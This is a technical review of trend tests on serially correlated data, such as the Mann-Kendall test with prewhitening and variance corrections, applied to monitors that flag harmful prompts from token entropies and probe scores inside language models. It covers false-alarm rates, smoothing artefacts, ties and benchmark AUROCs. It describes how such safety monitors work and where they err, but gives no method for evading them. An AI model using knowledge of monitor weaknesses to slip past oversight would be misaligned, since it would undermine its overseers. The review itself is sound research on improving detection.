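The procedure became popular and finds more trends, but many of them are false. Even a trendless series has some slope by chance, and dependence makes large chance slopes more common. Step 2 shrinks the noise, and step 3 then adds the whole chance slope back. A rough calculation for long AR(1) series gives Z a standard deviation of 1/(1 − φ) with trend-free prewhitening and √[(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)] without correction. At φ = 0.5 these are 2 and 1.73, so trend-free prewhitening would reject about 33% of trendless series at a nominal 5%, compared with 26% without correction.

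Serinaldi and Kilsby reach the same conclusion through algebra and simulation, using 1,000 AR(1) series per setting and lengths from 20 to 250. They describe the original method as completely ineffective. They fix it by dividing the prewhitened residuals by 1 − φ before adding the trend line back, which restores the proportion between trend and noise, and by correcting the estimate of φ for bias. With both changes, the rejection rate stays close to 5% except when φ is high. They note that the R package zyp already rescales the residuals. Two programs that both offer "trend-free prewhitening" can therefore give quite different p-values.

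Zhang and Zwiers (2004) had answered Yue and Wang in a published comment. They favoured an iterative method by Wang and Swail, which estimates slope and correlation in turn until neither changes and rescales the series so that the trend keeps its size. As Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020) report in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation*, Zhang and Zwiers found that this kept false trends rare without costing power. Bayazit and Önöz returned to the question in 2007, with simulations that made the answer depend on the length of the record and the size of the trend. Hamed argued in 2009 that every side had a point. Without prewhitening, the test rejects too often. Prewhitening before removing the trend overestimates φ. Removing the trend first underestimates φ, because the fitted line also absorbs slow drift that really belongs to the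 dependence. He fitted both at once, in the model

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + a + bt + eₜ,

and corrected the estimate of φ for bias. In Serinaldi and Kilsby's simulations this performed about as well as the iterative method and slightly better than repaired trend-free prewhitening. For AR(1) noise around a straight line, the matter seems settled: estimate the two jointly or iteratively, and keep slope and noise in proportion.

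Collaud Coen and colleagues applied the methods to seven observed atmospheric records of 10 to 60 years, including aerosol measurements from Illinois and temperature levels above a Swiss station. For the number of aerosol particles, they computed 40 trends over different periods and averaging intervals. The uncorrected test found 35 of them significant at the 5% level, original trend-free prewhitening found 37, and plain prewhitening and the Wang-Swail method each found 27. Trend-free prewhitening thus found more significant trends than the uncorrected test, which is consistent with the rough calculation above.

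Across all the records and periods of at least ten years, they put the false positives of the more permissive methods at 32% to 47%. Nobody knows which trends in a measured record are real, so they counted a trend as false if plain prewhitening did not confirm it. Any real trends that plain prewhitening missed would therefore count as false too. They propose declaring a trend only if both plain and trend-free prewhitening find it, and taking its size from a third, variance-corrected method.

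### Correcting the variance instead

The other family of remedies leaves the series alone and repairs the standard deviation. Hamed and Rao multiply the usual Var(S) by

n/n* = 1 + 2/[n(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ (n − k)(n − k − 1)(n − k − 2) rₖ,

where n* is the effective sample size, rₖ is again the lag-k correlation of the ranks and the sum runs over the lags. They advise counting only the lags at which the correlation is statistically significant. Yue and Wang published a related correction in 2004, which like Hamed and Rao's starts by removing the apparent trend.

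The Hamed-Rao formula reduced false rejections in Yue and colleagues' trendless series, but the rate remained far above 5% for series of 20 and 50 values. With 150 values, it was slightly below 5% for most φ. The significance rule may partly explain the high rates in short series, because an estimated correlation from 20 values has to exceed roughly 0.44 to be significant, so a series with a true φ of 0.3 usually gets no correction. The method has nonetheless spread beyond hydrology. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ in the Context of Forecasting Critical Transitions* (2020) recommends it when data are limited for early-warning signals, which are statistics whose rise may indicate that a system is about to change abruptly.

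Romano and Tirlea take a different route to the variance. They estimate their limit formula from the ranks of the series, using lags up to the cube root of n, and divide S by the resulting standard deviation. They then shuffle the values many times, compute the same ratio for each shuffle and compare the observed ratio with these. If the values are independent, the test is exact at any length. If they are dependent, its error rate approaches the nominal one as the series grows. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting with AR(1) series and one-sided tests at 5%:

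| φ | Test | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Uncorrected | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.2 | Corrected | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.6 | Uncorrected | 18.3% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | Corrected | 3.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| −0.6 | Uncorrected | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| −0.6 | Corrected | 4.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 4.3% |

The factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) predicts uncorrected rates of 9% and 21% for the two positive values of φ, close to what they found. The corrected test handles positive dependence well, even with ten values. The odd 19.2% seems to come from the choice of lags. With 50 values the cube-root rule stops at three lags, which makes the estimated variance much too small at φ = −0.6 because the correlations alternate in sign. Alternation also causes trouble in another of their simulations, which interleaves two independent AR(1)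 series with φ = 0.6. There the corrected test rejects 0.9% of trendless series at n = 10 and 10.4% at n = 50. A conversation in which user and assistant take turns could produce roughly this kind of scores.

They don't report power for these simulations, although correcting for serial correlation reduces it. With independent noise, the two-sided 5% test detects a rise of two standard deviations over 30 values about 85% of the time. If φ is 0.5 and the correction is perfect, the detection rate drops to roughly 40%. The uncorrected test would flag more of these series, but it would also flag many with no trend.

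### The login-credentials prompt, corrected

The harmless prompt about an email asking for login credentials gave 11 entropies, an S of −37 and a Z of −2.80. We consider two hypothetical levels of dependence among these entropies, very weak (φ = 0.06) and moderate (φ = 0.5).

| Assumed φ | Formula | Variance factor | Z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | −2.80 | 0.005 |
| 0.06 | (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) | 1.13 | −2.64 | 0.008 |
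| 0.06 | Hamed and Rao | 1.09 | −2.68 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) | 3.00 | −1.62 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | Hamed and Rao | 2.10 | −1.93 | 0.053 |

At φ = 0.06, the fall is still significant at the 1% level, so the false alarm remains. This false alarm and those for the other harmless prompts disappear at φ = 0.5. The two formulas differ because (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) is a limit for long series. A series of 11 values has few pairs that are several steps apart, so distant lags contribute less and using the limit overcorrects.

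Both rows for φ = 0.5 optimistically assume that φ is known. An estimate from 11 values has a standard error of about 0.3 and tends to be too low. It would need to exceed about 0.59 to be significant, so a procedure that corrects only for significant correlation would usually make no correction for this prompt, even if the true φ were 0.5.

### Resampling, averaging and known cycles

A block bootstrap avoids formulas for the variance altogether. It builds artificial series that keep the short-range dependence of the original but lose its trend, and checks how extreme the real S is among them. Tamang and colleagues use the moving-block version for temperature records of 39 years:

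1. Find the number of steps r over which the correlation is significant, and set the block length l to r + 1.
2. Cut the series into all n − l + 1 overlapping blocks of that length.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them until they cover the original length.
4. Compute S for the artificial series, and repeat 3,000 times.
5. Declare a trend if the real S lies outside the middle 95% of the artificial values.

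Khaliq and others compared these corrections in 2009 and found that prewhitening was conservative in detecting trends, while variance corrections and the block bootstrap both performed well on dependent series. But the bootstrap needs a long enough series to draw blocks from. With 11 values and blocks of three, there are only nine possible blocks, which overlap heavily, and each artificial series uses four of them.

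Averaging daily values into monthly means, or token scores into sentence means, is meant to be an easier way to get nearly independent values, but Collaud Coen and colleagues found that it often fails. In five of their seven records, going from daily values to monthly means lowered the lag-1 correlation by less than 0.2. In an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, averages over successive blocks of ten still have a correlation of 0.52 with their neighbours. Averaging in that case reduces the number of values by nine tenths and still leaves a variance factor of around 3.

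Some of the resemblance between nearby values comes from a cycle of known period, such as the seasons. The seasonal Kendall test of Hirsch and colleagues removes such a cycle by computing S separately for each calendar month and adding the twelve values. If the months are independent of each other, the variances of the S values add as well. The test uses only 120 of the 1,770 pairs in five years of monthly data, but a record no longer appears to rise merely because it starts in winter and ends in summer. If some months rise and others fall, their S values offset each other, so Collaud Coen and colleagues accept a single yearly trend only if the seasons agree.

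The obvious cycle in a conversation has a period of two, since user messages alternate with replies. A seasonal test would compare user messages only with each other, and likewise replies, but it would not correct for ordinary dependence between successive messages. In 1984, Hirsch and Slack accounted for dependence between seasons by adding the covariances between the monthly counts to the variance, which requires enough years of data to estimate those covariances.

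### Trend or persistence?

In the AR(1) model, correlations fade quickly as the gap between values grows. Many natural records instead appear to have long-term persistence, in which correlations fade so slowly that wet or dry spells can last for decades. A common model of this persistence is fractional Gaussian noise, whose Hurst parameter H is 0.5 for independent values and approaches 1 as persistence strengthens.

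No constant factor can correct for this, because the sum of the correlations grows without limit as the series gets longer. For H = 0.8, the variance of S is roughly n⁰·⁶/3 times its value for independent data, or about 5 times for 100 values and 21 times for 1,000. The uncorrected 5% test would then find false trends in about 40% of the shorter series and two thirds of the longer ones. Hamed's 2008 version of the test estimates H and calculates the variance of S from the correlations that H implies. This works if the model is right and the estimate of H is good, but both are hard to judge from a short record.

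Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated persistent series and found that tests which ignore persistence greatly overstate the significance of trends. They proposed a test that allows for persistence, but added that it might be better to admit that statistical significance "is meaningless when discussing poorly understood systems". The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad (2005), in *Naturally trendy?*, replied that they were setting statistics against physics, and asked why global temperature should behave like a molecule in Brownian motion. Koutsoyiannis (2005), in *Two comments on "Naturally trendy?"*, defended Cohn and Lins and argued that the standard statistics of climatology are incorrect. The disagreement is mainly about where the null hypothesis should come from. Benestad wants to base it on knowledge of the system, and Cohn and Lins say that without such knowledge there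 is little reason to prefer one null over another.

Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018) illustrate the problem in *Untenable nonstationarity* with two artificial river records of 100 years. One is independent noise with a step added in its mean. The other is fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.8 and no change in its mean. Both seem to shift around 1974. They applied a standard test for abrupt change, closely related to the Mann-Kendall test, and four versions of it that correct for AR(1) dependence or long-term persistence. All five tests found a change at the 5% level in both records. The autocorrelation on either side of the break was not significant, which a sensible analyst would take as confirmation of the change.

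The example is a little unfair. The trendless record came from a simulated series of 2,000 values, and Serinaldi and colleagues remark that similar stretches are easy to find by glancing along such a series. Any 5% test will reject on a stretch chosen because it looks like a shift. The example does show that a single short record can look the same under either explanation, whichever correction is used, but it doesn't prove that corrected tests have the wrong error rate. Serinaldi and colleagues' analysis of 250 American rivers is harder to dismiss. When they estimated the dependence from long daily records rather than from the few dozen annual values, the test results changed dramatically.

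Blain (2013) points out that people commonly read a rejection as evidence of a trend, although dependence alone can cause a rejection. The meaning of "no trend" can also be unclear in short stretches. Romano and Tirlea construct a series that climbs a step at a time and occasionally drops back to the bottom. Its statistical properties never change, so it has no long-run trend, but almost any short stretch of it rises. To detect such climbs, they suggest a local version of the statistic, which compares only values within a fixed distance of each other.

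A hydrologist has only one history of each river, but the operator of a language-model monitor can collect scores from thousands of harmless responses and measure how often they produce a large S. The operator does not need to know whether a rise within one response is a "true" trend or persistence, as long as such rises are more common in harmful responses than in harmless ones. This answers the philosophical objection fairly well, but the operator could also use the same harmless responses to set a threshold directly, without any correction.

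### What a correction can change in a detector

If all the texts in a benchmark give series of the same length and the analyst corrects them all for the same φ, a variance correction divides every Z by the same number. At φ = 0.5, Z-scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 become 1.73, 1.15 and 0.58. Their order doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC or the share of harmful texts caught at any false-positive rate the analyst sets on labelled cases. The correction can change which texts are flagged only if the analyst takes the threshold from a table of the normal distribution.

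The argument is less exact for plain prewhitening, because yₜ = xₜ − φxₜ₋₁ can reverse the order of individual pairs and change S itself, so a few texts may switch places in the ranking. But in long AR(1) series, prewhitening gives the same ratio of trend to noise as the variance correction, so there is no general reason to expect better separation.

Correction can change the ranking of texts that differ in length or dependence. A text with a Z of 2.5 and φ = 0.5 has a corrected Z of 1.44, which puts it behind a text with a Z of 2.0 and φ = 0.06, whose corrected Z is 1.88. Differences in length alone matter less, because the long-series factor does not depend on length. The factor varies with length only in finite-length formulas such as Hamed and Rao's.

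The correction can make the ranking better or worse. If scores are more strongly serially correlated in harmless texts, it moves those texts down the ranking and the AUROC should rise. If the correlation is stronger in harmful responses, perhaps because they stay on one dangerous subject, it moves down the texts the monitor is meant to detect. Estimating φ without removing the trend makes this problem worse, because the correction then reduces the strongest trends the most.

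Error in estimating φ is a further obstacle. Suppose two texts each have 11 scores, a true φ of 0.2 and a Z of 2.8. With a standard error of 0.3, estimates of −0.1 and 0.5 would be unremarkable, and the long-series factor would turn the two Z-scores into 3.1 and 1.6. The correction would then separate two equivalent texts by chance, and across a benchmark such errors would blur any real separation between texts. Pooling many texts gives a much steadier estimate, but using a single pooled φ again scales every Z by the same factor, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

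An intermediate option is to estimate φ separately for each kind of text that an operator can recognise in advance, such as code, prose and long conversations. Each estimate could draw on many series, and the correction would still differ between kinds. A single threshold on the corrected Z would then give more even false-alarm rates across kinds, which matters if the mix of traffic changes after the operator sets the threshold. The correction might also improve the ranking, depending on how much φ varies between kinds and which kinds contain the harmful cases.

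## How dependent, tied and short the signals inside language models are

The corrections matter only if the scores of real texts are serially correlated. Researchers have measured serial correlation in token entropies, in whole activations and in scores taken turn by turn. None of them was studying trend tests, so their figures need some interpretation before they can be applied to these tests.

### Entropy from token to token

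Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a detector of false answers that treats the entropies within an answer as independent draws. To check this assumption, they computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the entropies in each of 18,705 answers from ten models to questions from eight datasets. The median was 0.061. An answer with this median autocorrelation has an effective sample size of (1 − 0.061)/(1 + 0.061), or about 89%, of its length.

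In 15.8% of the answers, the estimate was above 0.3 or below −0.3. Much of this could be chance, because about 16% of estimates from independent series of 20 values also fall that far from zero. But 19.5% of answers fell outside limits that should contain 95% of independent series of the same length, which is better evidence of dependence. Like Hamed and Rao's significance rule, these limits miss moderate dependence in short answers.

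The median may also be a little low, because estimates from short series tend to fall below the true value. For answers of 20 tokens, an estimate of 0.061 would suggest a true φ somewhat above 0.1. The median correlation between values two tokens apart was about 0.03, whereas an AR(1) series with φ = 0.061 would have a correlation of only 0.004. The dependence may therefore fade more slowly than in an AR(1) model, at least in some answers.

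A minority of texts with more dependent signals can produce most of a monitor's false alarms. Suppose five sixths of harmless texts have φ = 0.06 and one sixth have φ = 0.5. By the rates given earlier for long series, a nominal 1% test would find trends in about 3.6% of all these texts, and about two thirds of those false alarms would come from the texts with φ = 0.5.

A distribution-free test works for any shape of distribution, but it can still require independent values. The Mann-Kendall test, for example, is distribution-free, yet serial correlation inflates its error rate. Villani and colleagues argue that dependence doesn't affect the error rate of their comparison test because the test is distribution-free, but this doesn't follow.

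Their measurement covers entropy at the output layer, not at the intermediate layers that Nikolenko and colleagues use. The questions called for short answers, the models always chose the most likely token, and answers stopped at 128 or 256 tokens at most. The 80 combinations of model and dataset, with about 500 answers each, should have given about 40,000 answers, but the autocorrelation analysis covers fewer than half of them, and the paper's account of it does not explain why. The results suggest that entropy in short answers usually has weak serial correlation, but they do not show that the same holds for other signals or for long responses.

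### Activations in deeper layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the dependence of whole activations. They subtract the average activation at each position and rescale the result so that its mean squared length is 1. The autocorrelation of a layer at lag τ is then

c(τ) = average of a(T) · a(T − τ),

where a(T) is the activation at a reference token, a(T − τ) is the activation τ tokens earlier, and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The average runs over many texts. Unrelated activations give 0 and identical ones give 1.

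They expected abstract content, such as the topic, to stay in the activations longer than details of wording. To test this, they trained a small five-layer model on an artificial language whose structure they knew exactly. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair, further rules replace each symbol in the pair with another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A symbol from the fourth round produces two tokens, one from the third produces four, and one from the second produces eight.

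If the model stores a record of such a symbol while it processes the tokens below it, activations should be similar within that stretch of tokens and stop being similar at its edge. The autocorrelation of the fourth layer did fall in steps, by a factor of seven between lags 3 and 4 and a factor of thirteen between lags 7 and 8. Records of the relevant symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation. The steps also appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned each level of the grammar. These results come from one grammar and one training run, but they match the prediction closely.

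Nobody knows the hidden structure of ordinary text, so the researchers used features from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins in five open models. Both the features' autocorrelation and the length of their runs, meaning the number of consecutive tokens for which a feature stayed active, grew with depth. The two measures had correlations across layers of between 0.50 and 0.93. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the mean run rose from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8. When the tokens of each text were shuffled, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so more frequent activation alone does not explain the growth.

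If a feature is active at 5% of tokens, even short runs averaging 1.8 tokens give its on-off series a lag-1 correlation of about 0.4. That is well above the figure for output entropy and close to the φ of 0.5 in the earlier examples. Some features stay active much longer, for tens of tokens.

Removing one persistent feature from the activations during a long run lowered the autocorrelation within the run by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the text collection. Removing a feature that was active at the start but did not last changed it by less than 1%. Size may explain part of this difference, since in Gemma 2 9B the persistent features made up about four times as much of the activation as the short-lived ones. But the effects differed by much more than a factor of four, so persistence itself probably matters too.

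In the deepest layers, the autocorrelation levels off above zero and stays there across the whole text. Cagnetta and Acevedo show that this plateau, which resembles very long memory, is an offset shared by all tokens of a text, and it survives when they shuffle the tokens. The offset cannot create a false trend, because adding a constant to every score leaves S unchanged. When Cagnetta and Acevedo remove each text's own mean, the autocorrelation grows with depth through roughly the first half of the network and then levels off or declines slightly.

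### Must a probe score inherit this?

A linear probe uses only one direction in the activations, while c(τ) sums over all of them. If C(τ) is the matrix of covariances between activations τ tokens apart, c(τ) is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The covariance of a probe's scores at the same lag is wᵀC(τ)w, where w is the vector of the probe's weights. The published measure is therefore an average over directions, weighted by variance, and the value for a single probe can be far above or below it.

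Suppose 10% of the variance lies along a direction with φ = 0.9, and the other 90% changes independently from token to token. The whole activation's lag-1 autocorrelation is then only 0.09. Scores from a probe along the persistent direction still have φ = 0.9, which inflates the variance of S about 19-fold in a long series, while scores from a probe along any of the other directions are independent and need no correction.

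A harmfulness probe probably has more serial correlation than the average direction, because harmfulness is more like a topic than a point of grammar. Earlier work that Cagnetta and Acevedo cite found that features for meaning change slowly along a text, while features for wording change quickly. Probes also tend to read layers near the middle of a model, where the autocorrelation without the offset has nearly reached its maximum. But some probes give very high scores to isolated words, which would lower the correlation between neighbours. An operator can check a particular probe by computing the autocorrelation of its scores on a few thousand harmless texts.

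### Conversation turns, and a formula for two series

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Ferdinand Schessl measures dependence from turn to turn in 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and several chatbots. The 66 metrics come from the text and its embeddings (numerical summaries of text), not from a chatbot's activations. Their mean lag-1 autocorrelations range from −0.393 to 0.922, and much of this range comes from how the metrics are built. Running totals are near the top, rolling averages are somewhat lower, and differences between successive turns often have negative autocorrelations. Three public collections of human conversations show roughly the same order.

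Schessl wants to know whether each metric is associated with a label, such as whether a reply is manipulative. Both the metric and the label are series, so both can be dependent. The usual approximation for the effective sample size of a correlation between them is

n_eff = n(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ),

where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the lag-1 autocorrelations of the metric and the label. Only their product matters, so if either series is independent there is nothing to correct. With 200 turns, a metric at 0.8 and a label at 0.33, the effective sample size is about 116.

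A trend test fits the same scheme, with time as the second series. Kendall's tau is then a rank correlation between the scores and their positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The positions have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 3/n, or 0.97 for a hundred tokens. Setting ρᵧ to 1 turns the formula into n(1 − ρₓ)/(1 + ρₓ), the correction for long AR(1) series from the previous section. In the example, the 200 turns then carry as much information as 22 independent ones. Schessl treats this version as a conservative bound because real labels have an autocorrelation below 1, but it is the usual case for a trend test on positively correlated scores.

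Simulations in the same paper show that dependence in the second series raises the false positive rate. With ρₓ at 0.5, a test that ignored dependence gave false positives in 4.7% of cases when the label was independent, 10.3% when ρᵧ was 0.35 and 24.0% when ρᵧ was 0.97. The last figure is close to the 26% that the uncorrected Mann-Kendall test gives at φ = 0.5.

Of the paper's 65 associations that passed an ordinary significance screen, 30 (46.2%) failed a test that allowed for dependence, which is its headline result. All 65 would have passed with the formula alone. The 30 failed under a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations, which also accounts for differences in level between conversations. Those differences don't affect a trend test within a single conversation, so 46.2% does not estimate how many trends would be false. The result is more relevant to validation, because an operator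 who checks a monitor on 10,000 turns from 200 conversations has much less evidence than 10,000 independent cases would give.

### Dependence that the monitor creates

Many monitors smooth their scores so that a single odd token does not trigger an alarm, but smoothing also makes neighbouring scores more alike. An exponential average moves a fixed fraction of the way from its previous value to each new score. When Schessl applied one with a weight of 0.3 to a metric with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.091, the autocorrelation rose to 0.653.

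The effect on a trend test is easy to derive for independent scores. The means of two overlapping windows of 16 tokens, k tokens apart, share 16 − k scores and have a correlation of 1 − k/16. The variance of S in a long series therefore grows by a factor of

1 + 2(15/16 + 14/16 + … + 1/16) = 16.

An exponential average with weight α behaves like an AR(1) series with φ = 1 − α, so its factor is (2 − α)/α, or 19 when α = 0.1.

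| Smoothing of independent scores | Variance factor | Actual rate at a nominal 5% | At a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Exponential average, weight 0.3 | 5.7 | 41% | 28% |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 16 | 62% | 52% |
| Exponential average, weight 0.1 | 19 | 65% | 55% |

Smoothing removes fast fluctuations and leaves slow ones. These look like trends in the uncorrected test, which compares them with the spread expected from independent values. Dependence already present in the scores adds little to this effect. For scores with φ = 0.5, a 16-token mean raises the factor from 3 to about 17, not to 3 × 16 = 48.

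The simplest remedy is to run the trend test on the unsmoothed scores. S already combines information from every pair of tokens, so smoothing first gains little. If the system stores only 16-token means, the operator can keep every sixteenth value so that the windows do not overlap. A response of 200 tokens then has only 12 values.

Some kinds of processing create a trend that a variance correction can't remove. One of Schessl's metrics uses a trailing window that fills over the first twenty turns. During that time, 2,719 of its 2,723 turn-to-turn changes were positive, whatever the conversation was about. An exponential average that starts at zero also climbs towards the typical score, even if the scores are constant. Starting it at the first score, or discarding the early values, avoids most of the problem.

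A running maximum is worse, since it can never fall. If the scores are independent and all different, the maximum after j tokens is the same as the maximum after i tokens with probability i/j. This probability averages one half over all pairs. Half of the pairs therefore rise on average and the rest tie, so tau averages 0.5 at every length. For 100 tokens whose scores have no trend, the average S is 2,475, more than seven of its usual standard deviations above zero. Running totals of scores that are never negative have the same fault.

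### Where ties come from

Ties can arise from number formats. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) notes that bfloat16 keeps 7 bits for the digits of a number, while float16 keeps 10. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only 128 different values, spaced 0.004 apart, so a probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. In float16 the same happens above about 0.9998. Both formats have much finer spacing for small numbers, so the ties are concentrated among high scores. A response that is plainly harmful throughout could have the same stored score at almost every token. Storing the probe's raw output before it is converted to a probability avoids most of this, because the raw output keeps growing where the probability is already close to 1.

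Rounding also affects scores that are nearly but not exactly equal. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how they round. Khatri measured this in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations at the end of a prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. In float16, the shift was about an eighth as large.

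These shifts changed only 0.076% of the verdicts that spam and sentiment probes gave on prompts. S could be more sensitive, because it depends on the order of every pair of values, while a verdict depends only on whether one score is above a threshold. Where a series is nearly flat, rounding could decide many of the comparisons. Khatri did not test rank statistics, so the size of this effect is unknown. The noise had no consistent direction, which suggests that it would make S less precise without pushing it up or down.

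Rounding can change the generated text itself. In bfloat16, changing the batch size caused 25% of the paired runs to differ by the twentieth token, even though the models always chose the most likely token. The same prompt can therefore produce a different response, with a different score series, when the server is busier.

Sparse features have far more ties than any number format creates. The feature in the earlier example was active at a quarter of the tokens, but in Gemma 2 2B even the thousand most active features in each layer are active at only 3% to 7% of tokens on average, according to Cagnetta and Acevedo. In a prompt of 11 tokens, a feature that is active 5% of the time would more often than not be zero throughout, so S would be zero too. Rarer features, which may include the most specific signs of harm, would be zero throughout even more often. For such signals, counting active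 tokens seems more sensible than using a trend test.

### How long the series are

The table compares the lengths of several kinds of series. The last column gives the tau that a two-sided 5% test requires if the scores are independent and have no ties.

| Series | Number of values | Tau needed |
|---|---|---|
| The four harmless prompts tested earlier | 9 to 12 (inferred) | 0.56 to 0.45 |
| All layers of a model with 2 to 8 billion parameters | 26 to 36 in four examples | 0.28 to 0.23 |
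| Conversation in Schessl's collection | median 35, range 5 to 507 | 0.24 at the median |
| Short answer at the limits set by Villani and colleagues | 128 or 256 | 0.12 or 0.08 |
| Reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens (illustrative) | 5,000 | 0.02 |

In short prompts, the small number of tokens limits the test more than serial correlation does. If the token entropies are as weakly correlated as those in short answers, correcting for the correlation would hardly change the result. If they are more strongly correlated, a dozen values are too few to estimate the correlation. Longer prompts, such as those with a pasted document or an elaborate jailbreak template, do not have this problem.

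Trend tests are harder to apply across layers. Each layer adds to the output of the layer below, so neighbouring values must be strongly dependent, and 32 layers may carry no more information than a handful of independent values. The signal may also follow much the same course in every text as the model computes its prediction, in which case "no trend" is the wrong null hypothesis. An operator would do better to compare the signal's course through the layers with its usual course for harmless texts.

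A long reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, has plenty of values for estimating the dependence. But as with other long texts, even slight, harmless drifts are significant, and correcting for dependence helps only a little. With 5,000 scores, a φ of 0.9 and a perfect correction, a trend is still significant when the later score is higher in 54% of the pairs.

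## Trend scores tested on harmful prompts

The closest published test of a trend statistic on internal signals uses prompts, which often provide few values for the Mann-Kendall test. In an ECML-PKDD 2026 paper, Nikolenko and colleagues track a layer's entropy from token to token and use tau as a detection score. Other groups track a harmfulness score from layer to layer at a single token. Both kinds of study compare trend with level, sometimes only in an appendix.

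### Entropy along the prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues ran prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. The Llama and Gemma models are base versions, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, so their entropy is unlikely to reflect a learned refusal. The logit lens gave one entropy value per token at each of eight evenly spaced layers. The researchers reduced each series to single numbers, such as its mean, maximum or tau, and used each number as a detection score. They did not train a classifier, but they had to choose for each model whether high or low scores indicate harm, because entropy tends to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise along them in Gemma.

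The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones come from UltraChat, which consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. This makes six pairs of datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The main results are for a layer about 69% of the way up each model, the position that did best on average across the three models. At that layer, tau has a mean AUROC of 0.798 in Llama, 0.752 in Qwen and 0.796 in Gemma, and Spearman's rho does almost the same. A score the paper calls monotonicity reaches 0.941, 0.941 and 0.759 in the same three models.

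The scores behind these averages vary widely. In Qwen, tau reaches 0.901 for WildJailbreak against AdvBench but only 0.541, close to chance, for UltraChat against StrongREJECT.

The results also vary with depth. In the last layer, tau's mean AUROC falls to 0.718 in Llama and 0.458 in Gemma but hardly changes in Qwen, at 0.743. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest in the middle of the network and that the final layer's processing disrupts it. For tau, this fits Llama and Gemma better than Qwen. Monotonicity peaks less sharply. In Llama it already reaches 0.931 by layer 4 and stays above 0.92 up to layer 26.

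### Whether the trend beats the level

The paper mainly claims that entropy trends separate harmful from harmless prompts better and more consistently than entropy levels do. Its main evidence comes from one pair of datasets, UltraChat and AdvBench, where tau ranges from 0.793 to 0.826 across the three models and mean entropy ranges from 0.617 to 0.889. Tau varies less across models, but mean entropy separates the prompts better in Qwen.

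The appendix gives averages over all six pairs for 24 features. The table shows some of them at the same layers.

| Feature of the entropy series | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Slope of a straight line | 0.838 | 0.931 | 0.772 |
| Mean | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Maximum | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Mean of the first three values | 0.773 | 0.920 | 0.819 |

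The ordinary slope beats tau in Llama and Qwen. Slope also measures trend, so this is evidence against using ranks, not against using trends. But level scores also beat tau, with mean entropy ahead in Qwen and maximum entropy ahead in Gemma. Level scores do even better at other layers. Mean entropy at the last layer reaches 0.912 in Llama and 0.919 in Qwen, compared with 0.842 and 0.819 for the best tau at any of the eight layers. In Gemma, maximum entropy reaches 0.860 and tau at most 0.832. Monotonicity is the only trend score that supports the claim that trend beats level, and it does so only in Llama and Qwen.

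The appendix may overstate how well many of the features perform, though. Reversing a detector's direction turns an AUROC below 0.5 into one above 0.5, so some software reports 1 minus the AUROC in such cases. The appendix may have done the same, since none of its more than 550 averages is below 0.5. For tau in Gemma's last layer, the main text gives 0.458 and the appendix 0.553. Flipping each pair with an AUROC below 0.5 before averaging would turn 0.458 into at least 0.542, which is consistent with the appendix figure. This is an inference from the tables, so anyone relying on the appendix should check the code.

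If the inference is right, the figures for levels are upper limits, because a feature could have a high average even though it points in opposite directions for different datasets, which would make it useless to an operator. Tau's figures at the 69% layer are the same in both places, so flipping did not raise them. One level figure also looks odd, because maximum entropy in Gemma has an AUROC of 0.584 for UltraChat against AdvBench in the main text, and the other five pairs would have to average 0.894 to give the 0.842 in the appendix.

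### Length and opening words

The mean of the first three entropies does surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.920 in Qwen, far above tau's. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so this mean can reflect only the first few words of the prompt. Unless harmful prompts reveal their purpose in the first three tokens, the feature must be picking up how the datasets word their openings. All four harmless prompts printed in the paper begin with an instruction such as "Write" or "Explain", and many benchmark prompts probably do the same.

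Maximum entropy at the first layer of Llama has an AUROC of 0.930, which suggests the same problem. The model has done so little processing by that layer that the score probably reflects vocabulary or length. Length could matter because a longer prompt has more chances of a high value. If the entropies were independent draws from one distribution, the longer of two prompts would have the higher maximum with probability n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the shorter length and n₂ the longer. Length alone would then produce an AUROC of 0.93 if the prompts in one class were about thirteen times as long as those in the other.

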